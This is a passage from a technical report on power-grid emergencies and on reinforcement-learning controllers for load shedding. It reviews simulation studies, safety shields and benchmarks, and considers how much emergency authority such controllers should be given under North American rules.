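Losing customers raises the frequency, but a large grid can absorb a loss of 1,500 MW. Texas generators and batteries responded with about 2,127 MW for every 0.1 Hz fall in frequency in 2025. If they respond as strongly to a rise, losing 1,500 MW of demand would raise the frequency by 0.07 Hz, and losing all 8,576 MW of large loads that had connected or received approval to connect by January 2026 would raise it by about 0.4 Hz. High voltage is probably the greater danger, because data centres are often clustered and lightly loaded lines produce reactive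 power, which raises the voltage.

In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about these loads, ordering seven actions. According to its announcement, reposted by the blog Avian Flu Diary (2026), the drops and oscillations take only seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses". Data centres may also weaken load shedding, since disconnecting a site that has already moved to its own generators does not reduce demand on the grid. A NERC working group is studying how large loads affect load-shedding schemes (Ndusorouwa, 2026, *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG*).

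### Why the cases cannot give a success rate

Governments order inquiries into blackouts but seldom into faults that relays clear without anyone noticing. More than 18,000 of the 19,370 relay operations in 2024 were correct, and the public has no reason to hear about them.

An invented example shows how badly selective reporting can distort the record. Suppose a scheme acts 1,000 times and is wrong 10 times, and investigators write reports on 8 of the wrong actions and 4 of the 990 correct ones. The scheme failed in 8 of the 12 reported cases, or 67%, but its true failure rate is 1%.

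Some successes came to light only because of a later failure. AEMO described South Australia's three earlier rescues in its report on the 2016 blackout. Argentina had for decades used schemes that disconnect generators, but it was the 2019 failure that drew a Senate hearing.

Near misses can also go unrecorded. Texas RE observed 12 incidents in 2025 in which large loads failed to ride through a disturbance, and none met the threshold for a reportable event. NERC has retired its metric for how often under-frequency load shedding operates, which would have recorded some of the successes.

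The bias in which events attract an inquiry makes the overall share of failures meaningless, and it would also affect a learned controller trained only on recorded blackouts. Comparisons within one disturbance are more reliable. On one afternoon in 2003, the same kind of relay shed load across the north-east, and some islands (sections cut off from the rest of the grid) survived while others collapsed. The differences between them, such as how many generators stayed connected, do not depend on that bias, although a single afternoon may not be typical.

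Better data on failures will not remove the bias, because calculating a success rate for emergency actions would also require records of the emergencies that ended without a blackout. The NERC working group plans to publish its first detailed report on misoperations by the end of 2026, focusing on incorrect settings and relay failures. The report should help engineers find bad settings sooner.

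## Learned emergency controllers: how they work and what tests show

Engineers wrote the rules that the relays and special protection schemes followed in these emergencies, but a learned controller gets its rule from training. Its designers choose what it measures, what it may do and how to score the result, and a training program searches for a rule that scores well. In the largest simulated test, a learned controller usually restored the voltage while disconnecting fewer customers than conventional relays did. But it did no better than the relays about thirteen times as often as the headline result implies. Almost all the evidence on learned controllers comes from simulators.

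### Load shedding as a learning problem

Much of this research concerns voltage that recovers too slowly after a short circuit. The short circuit lowers the voltage, which stalls motors in air conditioners. Stalled motors draw a lot of reactive power, so the voltage can stay low even after a relay has cleared the short circuit. Under-voltage relays respond by disconnecting preset blocks of customers at their own substations. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues argued in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) that these relays shed load unnecessarily because they don't exchange information with other substations.

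These emergency controllers were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated grid, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its rule to increase its total reward. The rule, or policy, is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights.

The simulated grid was a standard test model with 10 generators and 39 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. At each step the controller received the voltage at four buses and the share of load still connected at three of them. It could then cut up to 20% of the original load at each of those three buses.

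The reward at each step was

reward = c1 × voltage shortfall − c2 × load shed − c3 × penalty for invalid orders.

The shortfall is a negative number that adds up how far each bus is below the minimum voltage for that moment. An invalid order is one to shed load at a bus that has none left. If any voltage was still below 95% of normal more than four seconds after the fault cleared, the reward for that step was −1,000 instead. The minimum voltage rises with time, and a separate safety function, explained below, uses the same minimums:

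| Time since the fault cleared | Minimum voltage in the reward | Range allowed by the safety function |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.33 s | 70% of normal | 70–150% |
| 0.33–0.5 s | 80% | 80–150% |
| 0.5–1.5 s | 90% | 90–150% |
| After 1.5 s | 95% | 95–150% |

The constants c1, c2 and c3 determine how readily the controller disconnects customers. Suppose c1 and c2 are both 100, and four buses are at 85% voltage when the minimum is 90%. The total shortfall is 0.2, so the controller loses 20 points for each step at this voltage. It loses 50 points once for shedding half a unit of load, which is worthwhile if it ends the shortfall at least three steps sooner. If the designers raise c2 to 500, the controller loses 250 points for the same cut, which then has to end the shortfall at least 13 steps sooner.

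### Training by random search

Vu and colleagues trained the network with an algorithm called augmented random search, which works as follows:

1. Start with small random weights.
2. Choose several random directions in which to change the weights. For each direction, make two copies of the network, one with its weights moved slightly that way and one with them moved the opposite way.
3. Run every copy through a set of simulated faults and average its total reward.
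4. Rank the directions by the better score of each pair and keep the best ones.
5. Move the weights along each of the directions kept, in proportion to the difference between the pair's scores.
6. Make the changes a little smaller and repeat.

Suppose that raising one weight from 0.50 to 0.52 gives an average reward of −1,500, and lowering it to 0.48 gives −1,900. The algorithm therefore raises the weight. If the two rewards were equal, it would leave the weight alone. Because the algorithm needs only the total reward from each simulation, many processors can run simulations at once.

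The safety function is positive when every voltage is inside the allowed range and negative when any is outside it. For a range with midpoint m and half-width h, it equals h² − (V − m)², where V is the voltage furthest from the midpoint. The algorithm multiplies this value by a safety weight and adds the result to the reward. After each round, it doubles the weight if any voltage left the allowed range in any simulation and halves it otherwise.

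This penalizes violations during training, but nothing checks the controller's orders afterwards. Vu and colleagues claimed that the method improves safety, but not that it guarantees it.

The upper limit of 150% is also far too high for a real grid. In Spain in April 2025, solar plants disconnected when the recorded voltage was about 9% above normal. The safety function also favours high voltage. After 1.5 seconds, its midpoint is 122.5% and its half-width 27.5%, so a grid with every bus at normal voltage scores 0.275² − 0.225² = 0.025, while one at 110% scores 0.275² − 0.125² = 0.060. The trained controller may never have raised the voltage that far, because the reward includes a penalty for shedding load and the safety weight shrinks when nothing breaks the limits. But shedding load raises voltage, and neither the reward nor the safety function discouraged the controller from raising it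 to 110%.

The training used nine scenarios, with short circuits at three different buses lasting 0, 0.15 or 0.28 seconds. The three 0-second scenarios had no fault and were therefore identical. Vu and colleagues showed results for two faults, comparing the controller with one trained by the same algorithm without the safety function. In a training scenario with a 0.15-second fault at bus 4, the controller without the safety function left three of the four buses below 90% of normal voltage half a second after the fault cleared, and two were still below 95% after 1.5 seconds. The controller with the safety function met every requirement. It also did better on a fault at bus 7 that was not in the training set.

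Two faults show that the method can work, but not how often. Vu and colleagues also did not compare either controller with ordinary relays.

### What the Texas test found

Many of the same researchers made that comparison on a much larger grid in *Toward Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2023). They used a synthetic model of Texas with more than 3,000 buses and over 50 GW of peak load. Every 0.1 seconds their controller received 726 measurements and could cut up to 20% of the load at each of 258 buses around Houston, Dallas, Austin and San Antonio.

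Training took about 110 hours on 840 processor cores and covered 14,000 scenarios, which combined 140 fault locations with 100 patterns of load and generation. The researchers first trained a separate controller for each area, then trained it further on the scenarios it handled badly, and finally trained all the controllers together so that they would coordinate. They added a filter, based on the voltage-recovery standard, that blocks unnecessary orders. Conventional relays stayed in place as a backup, with longer delays than usual.

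The test used 280 new fault locations and 200 new patterns, or 56,000 scenarios. According to the abstract, the controller shed 26% less load on average and outperformed the relays in 99.7% of the test scenarios. That would leave about 168 scenarios in which it did not. The results section gives different numbers:

| Test scenarios | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No load shedding needed | 18,962 | The controller shed no load in 18,914 and shed load needlessly in 48 |
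| Load shedding needed | 37,038 | The controller scored higher than the relays in 94.147%, and no higher in about 2,168 |

The results also give 99.74%, but for the 14,000 training scenarios, which is probably where the headline figure came from. The abstract of the journal version, *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), repeats 99.7%. According to the more detailed figures, the controller failed to beat the relays in about one in 17 of the unseen emergencies that required load shedding.

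The 2023 version does not describe what happened in those 2,168 scenarios. It concludes only that a small number of extreme cases still need backup controls. A lower score could mean that the controller shed slightly more load than the relays to achieve the same recovery, or that the voltage never recovered. If the controller scored lower at the same ten fault locations in all 200 grid conditions, those locations would account for 2,000 of the scenarios, and engineers could leave them to the relays. Lower scores scattered across the state would be harder to anticipate.

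In one successful case, after a fault near Dallas, the controller restored the voltage by shedding about 1,300 MW. The relays shed more than 1,750 MW, but the voltage still fell short of the standard. Huang and colleagues attributed a similar result in training to the timing and location of the cuts. A relay acts only after the voltage at its own bus has stayed low for a preset time. The controller has readings from all four areas, so it can shed load early and close to the stalled motors.

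The 48 needless cuts are about 0.25% of the scenarios that required no load shedding. Needless cuts would probably be a larger share of all cuts on a real grid, because very few short circuits there require load shedding, whereas two-thirds of the test scenarios did. At the 0.25% rate, a grid with 1,000 faults a year that required no load shedding would have two or three needless cuts. The real number may be lower, because the study modelled summer conditions and included faults that took up to 0.4 seconds to clear, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

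The comparison with fixed relay rules is reasonable, since utilities use those today, but it does not show that learning is the best replacement. Huang and colleagues left out control by repeated optimisation because it was too slow for a problem of this size on their computers.

### Barrier functions and shields

A controller trained with a fixed penalty may still violate a limit if the gain elsewhere is large enough. A barrier function makes this less likely because its penalty grows without limit as the grid approaches the boundary. For example, if the penalty is 1 divided by the distance to a minimum voltage of 90%, it is 20 at 95%, 100 at 91%, and 1,000 at 90.1%. *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems* (2021) used a barrier function for load shedding, with voltage limits that tighten as time passes after the fault. A barrier used in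 the reward applies only during training.

A shield checks each action while the controller is running. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on controllers that can disconnect a line or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead and blocks the action if any line would exceed 98% of its limit.

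Malik trained the controllers on a 14-bus grid and then forced a line out of service. He compared a single learned policy, with and without the shield, with a two-layer design in which the upper layer chooses a switching goal and the lower layer checks it. The figures are averages over 20 runs:

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Peak line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
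| Single policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two layers with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The unshielded policy lasted 164 steps without the forced outage, so it was much more fragile under stress. But on a larger grid of 118 buses it survived all 200 steps, and its peak line loading was 88%, compared with 91% for a version with the shield alone. Malik does not mention forced outages in that test. The evidence is also weak because it comes from a single-author preprint that still contains an instruction to replace the figures. The preprint describes the shield inconsistently, as substituting the nearest safe action in one part and no action in another.

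The shielded policy reached 114% loading even though the shield rejects actions predicted to exceed 98%. Rejecting a bad action and doing nothing instead does not remove an overload that an outage has already caused. Doing nothing is usually safe on an ordinary day, but in Argentina in 2019 a scheme that did nothing let the grid collapse. A shield for load shedding therefore needs a fallback that can shed load, such as the delayed relays in the Texas study.

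A shield also depends on its model of the grid. Malik's shield made its predictions with the same simulator that served as the grid, so they were close to ideal, and he acknowledged that real use would need a fast and reliable substitute. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warned that any mismatch between model and grid can make such methods less safe. In South Australia in 2016, a shield using AEMO's models would have wrongly assumed that the wind farms would stay connected through repeated voltage dips. A shield that looks only one step ahead would also miss overloads that take many minutes to bring a line down, as in Ohio in 2003.

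A controller can replace an unsafe action with a similar safe one instead of vetoing it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Converter-Grid Interaction Stability Guaranteed Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems*, did this for batteries that support the grid's frequency and reported no violations. Their guarantee covers only unstable interaction between the battery's power electronics and the grid, one of the ways an emergency action can go wrong.

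### A month of operation in RL2Grid

Most studies choose their own grid and faults, which makes their results hard to compare. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) built a common benchmark, *RL2Grid*, with staff from the French, British and German grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz. A controller has to keep a simulated grid running for a month, in five-minute steps, by switching connections or changing generator output. Its score is the share of the month that the grid survives.

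The table shows the best score among three standard learning algorithms that switch connections. In the last column, the algorithms are combined with a simple rule written by people. While every line is below 95% of its capacity, the rule either leaves the grid alone or restores its original layout.

| Simulated grid | Learning alone | Learning with a written rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
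| 36 buses, maintenance and random outages | 6% | 29% |
| 118 buses, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 buses, maintenance, random outages and batteries | 7% | 28% |

On the larger grids, the best of these controllers kept the power on for only about six to nine days. Controllers that changed generator output did worse, and their best score was 25%.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained a controller with safety limits on the 14-bus grid, using an adjustable penalty similar in principle to that of Vu and colleagues. The controller performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than the versions trained without limits. Adding safety to the reward can therefore make learning harder without producing a safe controller.

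These scores probably understate what learning can do, because the researchers used general-purpose algorithms and capped computing time at 48 hours. The scores are also of little use for judging load shedding, because the benchmark ends the run at any failure to meet demand, so a controller cannot save the grid by disconnecting customers. Load shedding is also easier to choose in one respect, because cutting a little more load usually has a slightly larger effect, while a single substation in the benchmark can have more than 65,000 possible layouts.

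The benchmark is simpler than a real grid, which can have thousands of buses and must be able to withstand the loss of any single component, not only the random outages in the simulation. The survey *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the gap between such test cases and real grids as a significant remaining challenge.

### Learned models that set the amount

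Machine learning can also calculate how much load to disconnect while a conventional trigger determines when to act. In *Scalable Learning for Optimal Load Shedding Under Power Grid Emergency Operations*, Zhou, Park and Zhu (2021) trained neural networks to learn the best cuts for many possible failures. Each load centre then uses its own neural network to calculate its cut from local measurements, which avoids the delay of communicating with a central computer. However, two different failures can produce similar local readings, as heavy load and a distant fault did for the distance relays in 2003. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a 14-bus grid.

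In *Response-Driven Optimal Emergency Control of Power Systems*, researchers from Xi'an Jiaotong University and the State Grid Corporation of China built the output of a learned model into a conventional optimisation that enforces physical limits. They wanted to avoid both the slowness of full optimisation and "the safety risks of end-to-end AI". They also noted that schemes based on look-up tables can choose the wrong action for a failure that isn't in the table.

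The nearest equivalent for an actual protection scheme is a prototype that uses machine learning to find better arming levels for remedial action schemes. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the American government laboratory that led both load-shedding studies above, developed it. PNNL's *TRAST, Preventative Measures for Real-World Reliability* describes the work with the utilities PacifiCorp and Idaho Power. PNNL tested the prototype on the scheme at the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming, under realistic, near real-time conditions.

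With this division of labour, a bad calculation can make the scheme disconnect too much or too little, but it cannot trigger the scheme when there is no disturbance. Engineers can also compare a proposed level with the existing one before using it. American utilities must report revisions to such schemes before putting them into service.

### Advice to operators and action on the grid

Grid operators describe machine learning mainly as a source of advice. ERCOT's white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents it as decision support that gives operators insights and recommendations so they can decide faster. PNNL's *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024) likewise describes a grid that uses machine learning while keeping human experts involved. Operators can reject a bad recommendation, though it can still mislead them.

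The table separates calculation from action in the projects closest to practical use:

| Project | What the software calculates | What acts on the grid | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | Forecasts and recommendations | Operators | Operator's own description |
| PNNL's arming tool | Arming levels for a scheme | The existing scheme | Prototype tested on one scheme |
| Jiangsu control centre, China | Voltage and loss settings every five minutes | Not stated in the summary | Tests on snapshots of the real grid |
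| ISO New England | Voltage settings | Nothing outside the simulation | Tests on the operator's grid model |
| Texas load shedding | Cuts at 258 buses every 0.1 seconds | Nothing outside the simulation | Synthetic grid |

The Jiangsu project came closest to running a learned controller on a live grid. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reported that engineers deployed a software prototype in the provincial control centre to keep voltages in range and reduce losses, not to stop a collapse. The prototype calculated an action in less than 20 milliseconds, but it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes, and at that interval its speed would not help much in an emergency.

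Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested learned voltage control on a simplified version of the detailed model used by ISO New England, which runs the grid in six north-eastern states. Their paper is titled *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, but all the tests were simulations, and they wrote that practical deployment "remains nascent".

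None of these papers or operators' statements documents a learned controller with authority to act in an emergency. A utility could be using one without having published anything, but there is no public evidence from a real emergency to show whether such a controller works. In his 2023 lecture, Huang listed the need for operators and engineers to trust a controller's decisions as an obstacle. He added that the complexity of these methods makes results hard to reproduce.

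### Where the simulator differs from the grid

Learned controllers can tolerate some errors in the grid model they are trained on. Shi and colleagues trained controllers on a model of a 200-bus grid with deliberately wrong line impedances, in one version by up to 20% on every line, and then tested them on the correct model. The controllers still brought the voltage back into range, usually in one step. Other controllers, trained on the New England model, also handled ten combinations of line outages that were not in their training.

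Randomly changing line impedances in a model does not add equipment settings that the model leaves out. The models of South Australia's grid omitted the limit on how many voltage dips its wind turbines would ride through, so a controller trained on them would have learned that the wind farms always recover. The Texas study used a single model of equipment behavior for all its scenarios, so none of its 56,000 tests could reveal a setting missing from that model.

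An order may also have a different effect on a real grid than in simulation. A simulated cut of 20% removes 20% of the load at that bus, but the relief could be much smaller on a real feeder with solar panels. A simulated controller can order a cut of 7%, but a substation with five equal feeders can shed load only in steps of 20%. Real breakers also take time to open. Suppose a controller cuts 5% of load every 0.1 seconds until the voltage starts to rise, and each order takes 0.3 seconds to work. It will have ordered cuts totaling 15% before the first customers lose supply. Training can correct for this delay only if the simulator includes it.

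The Texas controller also needs far more data than a relay. If each of its 726 measurements had an independent 99.9% chance of arriving on time, at least one would be missing in just over half of all steps. In a real disturbance, failures would not be independent, because one broken communication link can remove a whole area's readings. India's northern control centre was missing data from many stations before the first collapse in 2012. The 2024 review of safe learning methods suggested calculating commands in advance and storing them near the breakers. It also called for separate software that continuously checks whether the communication links are working and whether equipment has carried out commands.

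Measurements that reach a controller may still be inaccurate. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) combined noisy readings with a model to better estimate customers' demand. In a simulation where a fixed rule controlled the grid, the better estimates kept the grid running substantially longer. This method addresses noisy data, but not the complete loss of data from part of the grid.

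Disturbances can also differ from those used in training. The "unseen" scenarios in the Texas study had new fault locations and load patterns, but each was still one short circuit in the same simulator. South Australia's blackout followed a rapid series of voltage dips, and the 2003 blackout followed hours of separate failures. Small tests also remain common. In *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) gave each generator on the 39-bus grid its own learned controller. The controllers stabilised the grid in all 24 trials, which covered five training faults and three new ones. Even if the trials were independent, 24 successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%.

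*Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argued for faster control by citing the 2011 Southwest blackout, which unfolded in 11 minutes and left operators too little time to understand the causes and respond. But a simulator built from the planning studies of the time would probably have left out the 92-kilovolt network, so a controller trained in that simulator could not have learned what happens when the network's transformers fail.

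Engineers could train controllers on sequences of faults, but the number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length. The 140 fault locations in the Texas training set can form 9,730 pairs and 447,580 groups of three, before counting the order and timing of the faults. Testing only the pairs under the same 100 patterns of load and generation would take 973,000 scenarios, about 70 times as many as the original training set.

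## How much authority the record supports giving a learned controller

A grid operator can use a learned controller without giving it emergency authority, which is permission to act in a disturbance without prior human approval. The record supports letting the controller set how much an existing scheme will disconnect. After long trials, the record could also support letting it shed a capped amount of load, if ordinary frequency relays remain as backup. The record does not support giving the controller full responsibility for defending the grid.

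This judgement rests on an analogy, because the inquiries examined devices that followed rules written by engineers. Their findings apply to a learned controller only where such a controller can fail in the same way as a relay or a special protection scheme.

### Speed and adaptation

Operators could not have acted in time in South Australia's 2016 blackout or in the last seconds of Spain's in 2025. Huang, who argues for learned control, wants it to handle grids of more than 20,000 buses within his five-second limit on computing time. His group compared two learned controllers with model-predictive control, which recalculates the best action from a model of the grid each time. On a 300-bus test grid, model-predictive control took 63.3 seconds and the learned controllers took 0.7 seconds. The learned controllers did most of their computing beforehand, during 9.5 to 11.6 hours of training.

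These figures favour learning over repeated optimisation, but not over relays. A relay and its breaker act several times faster, and even 0.7 seconds would have been too slow in South Australia. A learned controller is most useful when an emergency lasts between a few seconds and several minutes and the right action depends on the state of the whole network. The 2003 and 2011 blackouts both included such a phase.

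Huang also argues that learned controllers can adapt. One of his group's controllers takes measurements along with a short set of numbers that represents current grid conditions. Updating those numbers took 5.3 minutes and did not require retraining the network. Argentina's scheme ran with an outdated program for 59 days, long enough for such an update, but the update would have helped only if the grid model used for it showed that the Campana line was out.

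The group also tested its method on operating data from PacifiCorp, a utility in the western United States. In one simulated disturbance, the learned controller disconnected one 300 MW generator, while relays that detect loss of synchronism disconnected eight generators with a combined output of 1,000 MW. This single case study shows that such a controller can disconnect less generation than the relays, but not how often it does.

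Adaptation might also help where a device measured the wrong thing. The next table lists what a learned controller would have needed in five failures, along with simpler remedies. The controller requirements are inferred, while most of the simpler remedies come from the inquiries.

| Failure | What a learned controller would have needed | Simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio 2003 | Line loadings and voltages from several companies' grids | New relay limits; under-voltage load shedding |
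| S Line 2011 | The load on the transformer that the scheme protected | Measure that load |
| South Australia 2016 | Knowledge of the limit on voltage dips | Raise the limit |
| Argentina 2019 | A signal that one line was out, and training on that layout | Reprogram the scheme |
| Spain 2025 | Voltage readings near the plants, and equipment that absorbs reactive power | Automatic reactors; solar plants that control voltage |

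Each simpler remedy required someone to have noticed the problem first. A learned controller is attractive because it might act tolerably in a situation that nobody had noticed. That depends on how it behaves outside its training conditions, and most published tests stay close to them.

### Errors that come from the model

A learned controller inherits its training model's omissions, such as South Australia's limit on voltage dips or the Southwest's 92-kilovolt network. The 2024 review of safe learning methods warns of such mismatches in general terms. Huang himself lists security and adaptability among the weaknesses of learned control, and describes an outage as "almost prohibitive". Linking these warnings to particular blackouts is an inference.

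Wrong models also misled the engineers who set up ordinary schemes, so they are a reason to distrust learned controllers in particular only if learning makes the problem worse. It probably does in one respect, because training looks for the rule that scores best in the simulator, and that rule can depend on the simulator's mistakes. If simulated wind farms always recover from a voltage dip, shedding load after the fifth dip looks wasteful, and the controller learns to wait. Engineers could make the same mistake, but they usually add a margin because they know the model may be wrong.

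A learned rule is also harder to check. In 2006, operators could have found out with a phone call that the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line had a lower trip setting at one end. A neural network has no such setting to look up, so reviewers have to run it through many cases to find its mistakes, which again requires a simulator.

A single mistake in a central controller can also affect the whole grid. Suppose 100 relays each control an equal block of load and each fails independently 5% of the time. On average they shed 95 blocks, and the chance that more than 15 fail is far below 1%. One central controller that fails completely 5% of the time also sheds 95 blocks on average, but in one emergency out of 20 it sheds nothing. Western Europe got through the 2006 disturbance despite very patchy load shedding because so many relays were involved. But relay failures are not always independent. In India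 in 2012, utilities across the north had the same reason to neglect their equipment.

However, a learned controller like the one in the Texas study can measure the grid again after each action, as load-shedding relays do, and cut more load if the last cut was too small.

Unknown settings may call for a method that does not rely on learning. Albustami and Taha use a model to calculate the voltage at each plant's relay, and put bounds on the settings they do not know. If the data are too poor for a conclusion, the method flags the plant instead of calling it safe. In their tests, no plant it declared safe tripped within the relay's operating time. Huang wants learned controllers to do something similar by identifying their limitations and alerting operators in advance. Either approach might not have helped in South Australia, where the models appeared complete.

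### What a wrong action costs

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an interrupted megawatt-hour costs customers $10,000. A needless cut of 1 GW for one hour then costs $10 million, and a blackout of 30 GW for ten hours costs $3 billion. Let p be the chance that the cut prevents a collapse that would otherwise happen, and q the chance that it causes a collapse that would otherwise not happen. Then

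expected gain from acting = (p − q) × $3 billion − $10 million.

Acting is worthwhile if p − q exceeds 1 in 300, assuming a lost megawatt-hour does the same harm in both cases. It probably doesn't, because long outages do more harm per hour than short ones, and at least 210 people died in the Texas emergency. If a megawatt-hour lost in a blackout does twice as much harm as one lost by acting, the threshold falls to 1 in 600.

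The low threshold alone doesn't justify a controller that acts at the first sign of trouble, because the formula compares acting with doing nothing, and a real grid already has relays. Suppose a grid has 10,000 harmless faults in ten years, and a learned controller responds needlessly to 0.25% of them, the rate in the Texas simulation. It makes 25 needless cuts, which cost $250 million in total if each is 1 GW for an hour. In the same ten years, one emergency occurs that would cause a blackout unless something stopped it, and the learned controller stops it.

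| What the relays would have done in the emergency | Blackout cost that the controller saves | Gain after needless cuts | Gain disappears if needless cuts cause a collapse more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | $3 billion | $2.75 billion | 1 time in 27 |
| Prevented the blackout nine times out of ten | $300 million on average | $50 million | 1 time in 1,500 |

The better the existing relays work, the less a learned controller can add and the more its mistakes matter. This is a reason to try learned control first on problems that fixed schemes handle badly, such as slow voltage recovery, and to leave ordinary losses of generation to frequency relays.

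Shedding less load during real emergencies is worth little by comparison. In the Texas simulation's Dallas case, the learned controller cut about 450 MW less than the relays, which saves $4.5 million over an hour. If the controller also raised the chance of the $3 billion blackout by 1 in 600, the expected cost would be $5 million, more than the saving. In the Dallas case, the controller also restored the voltage better than the relays did, which is probably the more valuable result.

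### Why field experience cannot certify safety

Suppose a controller fails in 1 emergency out of 1,000. The chance that it gets through n independent emergencies without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 3,000. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 emergencies without a failure. If one failure occurs, the operator needs about 4,700 emergencies in total.

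No grid has had the 3,000 emergencies this test requires. At one emergency a year, a single grid would need 3,000 years. A hundred grids could together reach that number in 30 years, but only if they used the same controller and faced comparable emergencies. Retraining the controller would also change its rule, so much of the earlier evidence would no longer apply.

Engineers can measure needless action much sooner through shadow operation, in which a controller receives live measurements but its orders do not reach the breakers. On a grid with 1,000 harmless faults a year, three years without a needless order would rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 faults. But shadow operation shows only what the controller would have ordered, not how the grid would have responded.

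Simulators can generate thousands of emergencies in a few days. The Texas study had 37,038 test scenarios that required load shedding, about twelve times the number in the calculation. But an error in the simulator's model would affect all of them, so they were not independent for this purpose.

Conventional load shedding has never passed such a test either, because its relays have been through only a few large emergencies. Engineers trust it mainly because its effect is predictable. They can extend some of that trust to a learned controller if they limit what it can do so that even its worst order would not collapse the grid.

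### Four levels of authority

| Level | What people still decide | Worst result of a wrong output | Cases that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Whether to act | Operators take a harmful step or miss a danger | Ohio 2003, Southwest 2011, Mumbai 2020, Texas 2021 |
| Arming a fixed scheme | What triggers the scheme, and the range of allowed amounts | The scheme disconnects too much or too little | Argentina 2019, Mumbai 2020, Tasmania 2018 |
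| Capped action above independent frequency relays | The cap and the permitted actions | A needless cut as large as the cap | Ohio 2003, South Australia 2016, Spain 2025 |
| Full control | The design and training | A blackout | San Onofre 2011, Portland 2018 |

Operators in Ohio and the Southwest had time to act but lacked a clear picture of the danger, so advice from software that recognised it could have helped. The software would have had to get their attention, though, because the Imperial Irrigation District's operator was not watching the display that already showed the risk of overload. In Mumbai the companies knew of the danger, so advice could only have told them what to do. In Texas a forecast of further plant failures might have shortened the 19-minute gap between the first two orders to cut load. In Spain any advice given in the last seconds would have come too late.

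*Arming.* Argentina's scheme needed a new table of amounts when the network's layout changed, and Mumbai's island needed an updated figure for how much load to drop as imports rose through the day. Tasmania's scheme shows that such a calculation can work without machine learning. Engineers can also set minimum and maximum amounts that the software cannot override. Arming cannot fix a bad trigger, however. The S Line scheme would have done harm at any setting that let it disconnect generators.

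This is the highest level the evidence now supports. As at the Jim Bridger power station, the software works on an existing scheme whose behaviour its owners know.

At the capped-action level, the controller can order cuts by itself, but only up to a fixed total. A reasonable cap follows from ENTSO-E's recommendation that a special scheme which acts without cause should do no more harm than the loss of a single grid element. In South Australia in 2016, AEMO was keeping enough spare capacity to cover a sudden loss of 260 MW. A cap of that size would have allowed the cut of about 200 MW that might have kept the Heywood link closed. But a cap can also block a necessary cut. In Ohio in 2003, the Cleveland–Akron area needed to shed 1,500 MW, and a cap equal to the largest power station unit there would have allowed only roughly 1,200 MW.

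The cap has to apply to a whole disturbance, not to each order. The Texas controller could cut 20% of the load at a bus every 0.1 seconds, so five orders could disconnect all of its load in half a second.

The frequency relays have to stay independent, with their own measurements, settings and feeders. If the controller sheds feeders assigned to the relays, it weakens the protection against its own mistakes. For example, if customers are drawing 30 GW and the relays have to be able to shed half of that, the controller should take its 1 GW from the other 15 GW, excluding hospitals and other critical users. India's experience shows that independent relays help only if somebody checks that they work.

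A cap in megawatts does not prevent voltage problems. In Spain in 2025, a cut well within any sensible cap could have raised the voltage near a solar farm. A conventional relay should therefore be able to block a cut where the local voltage is already high, and the controller needs a way to absorb reactive power instead. Batteries would be a good first tool because discharging them needlessly does not disconnect any customers.

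The evidence does not yet support this level of authority outside trials. Before connecting a controller to the breakers, an operator would need years of shadow operation in which the controller issued few needless orders, and simulations in which independent engineers introduced missing settings, lost data and repeated faults. The controller should also have to outperform a fixed rule with the same cap, which might do nearly as well and would be easier to check.

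*Full control.* A controller at this level could open lines between regions, disconnect large generators and override or replace the frequency relays. A mistake could black out the whole grid. The San Onofre scheme blacked out San Diego the first time it operated. An opened link is also hard to restore, as operators found in Europe in 2006.

Huang's list of emergency actions includes disconnecting generators, as Argentina did for decades, and deliberately splitting the grid. Both can be useful, but none of the rescues depended on a device that could choose freely among all possible actions. An operator can get some of these benefits by using learned software to arm a scheme that performs one known action.

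### Present rules in North America

NERC's standards regulate devices by what they do and do not mention learned controllers. NERC defines a remedial action scheme as one that detects "predetermined" system conditions and automatically takes corrective action, and it excludes load shedding done only by distributed relays. A central learned controller that disconnects customers would probably count as such a scheme, although "predetermined" is an awkward word for the conditions a neural network detects. The controller would then need the same reviews as other such schemes, before it enters service and at least every five years afterwards.

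That review includes a check of whether the malfunction of a single component could set off a cascade. The check works well for hardware but less well for a learned controller, which can issue a harmful order while every component works correctly. Five years between reviews also looks long for software that its owner may retrain every season, unless each retraining counts as a functional change and triggers a new review.

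NERC's load-shedding standard, PRC-006, requires planners to design under-frequency programmes and show in simulation that they can cover a generation shortfall of up to 25% of load. A learned controller could work above such a programme but could not simply replace it.

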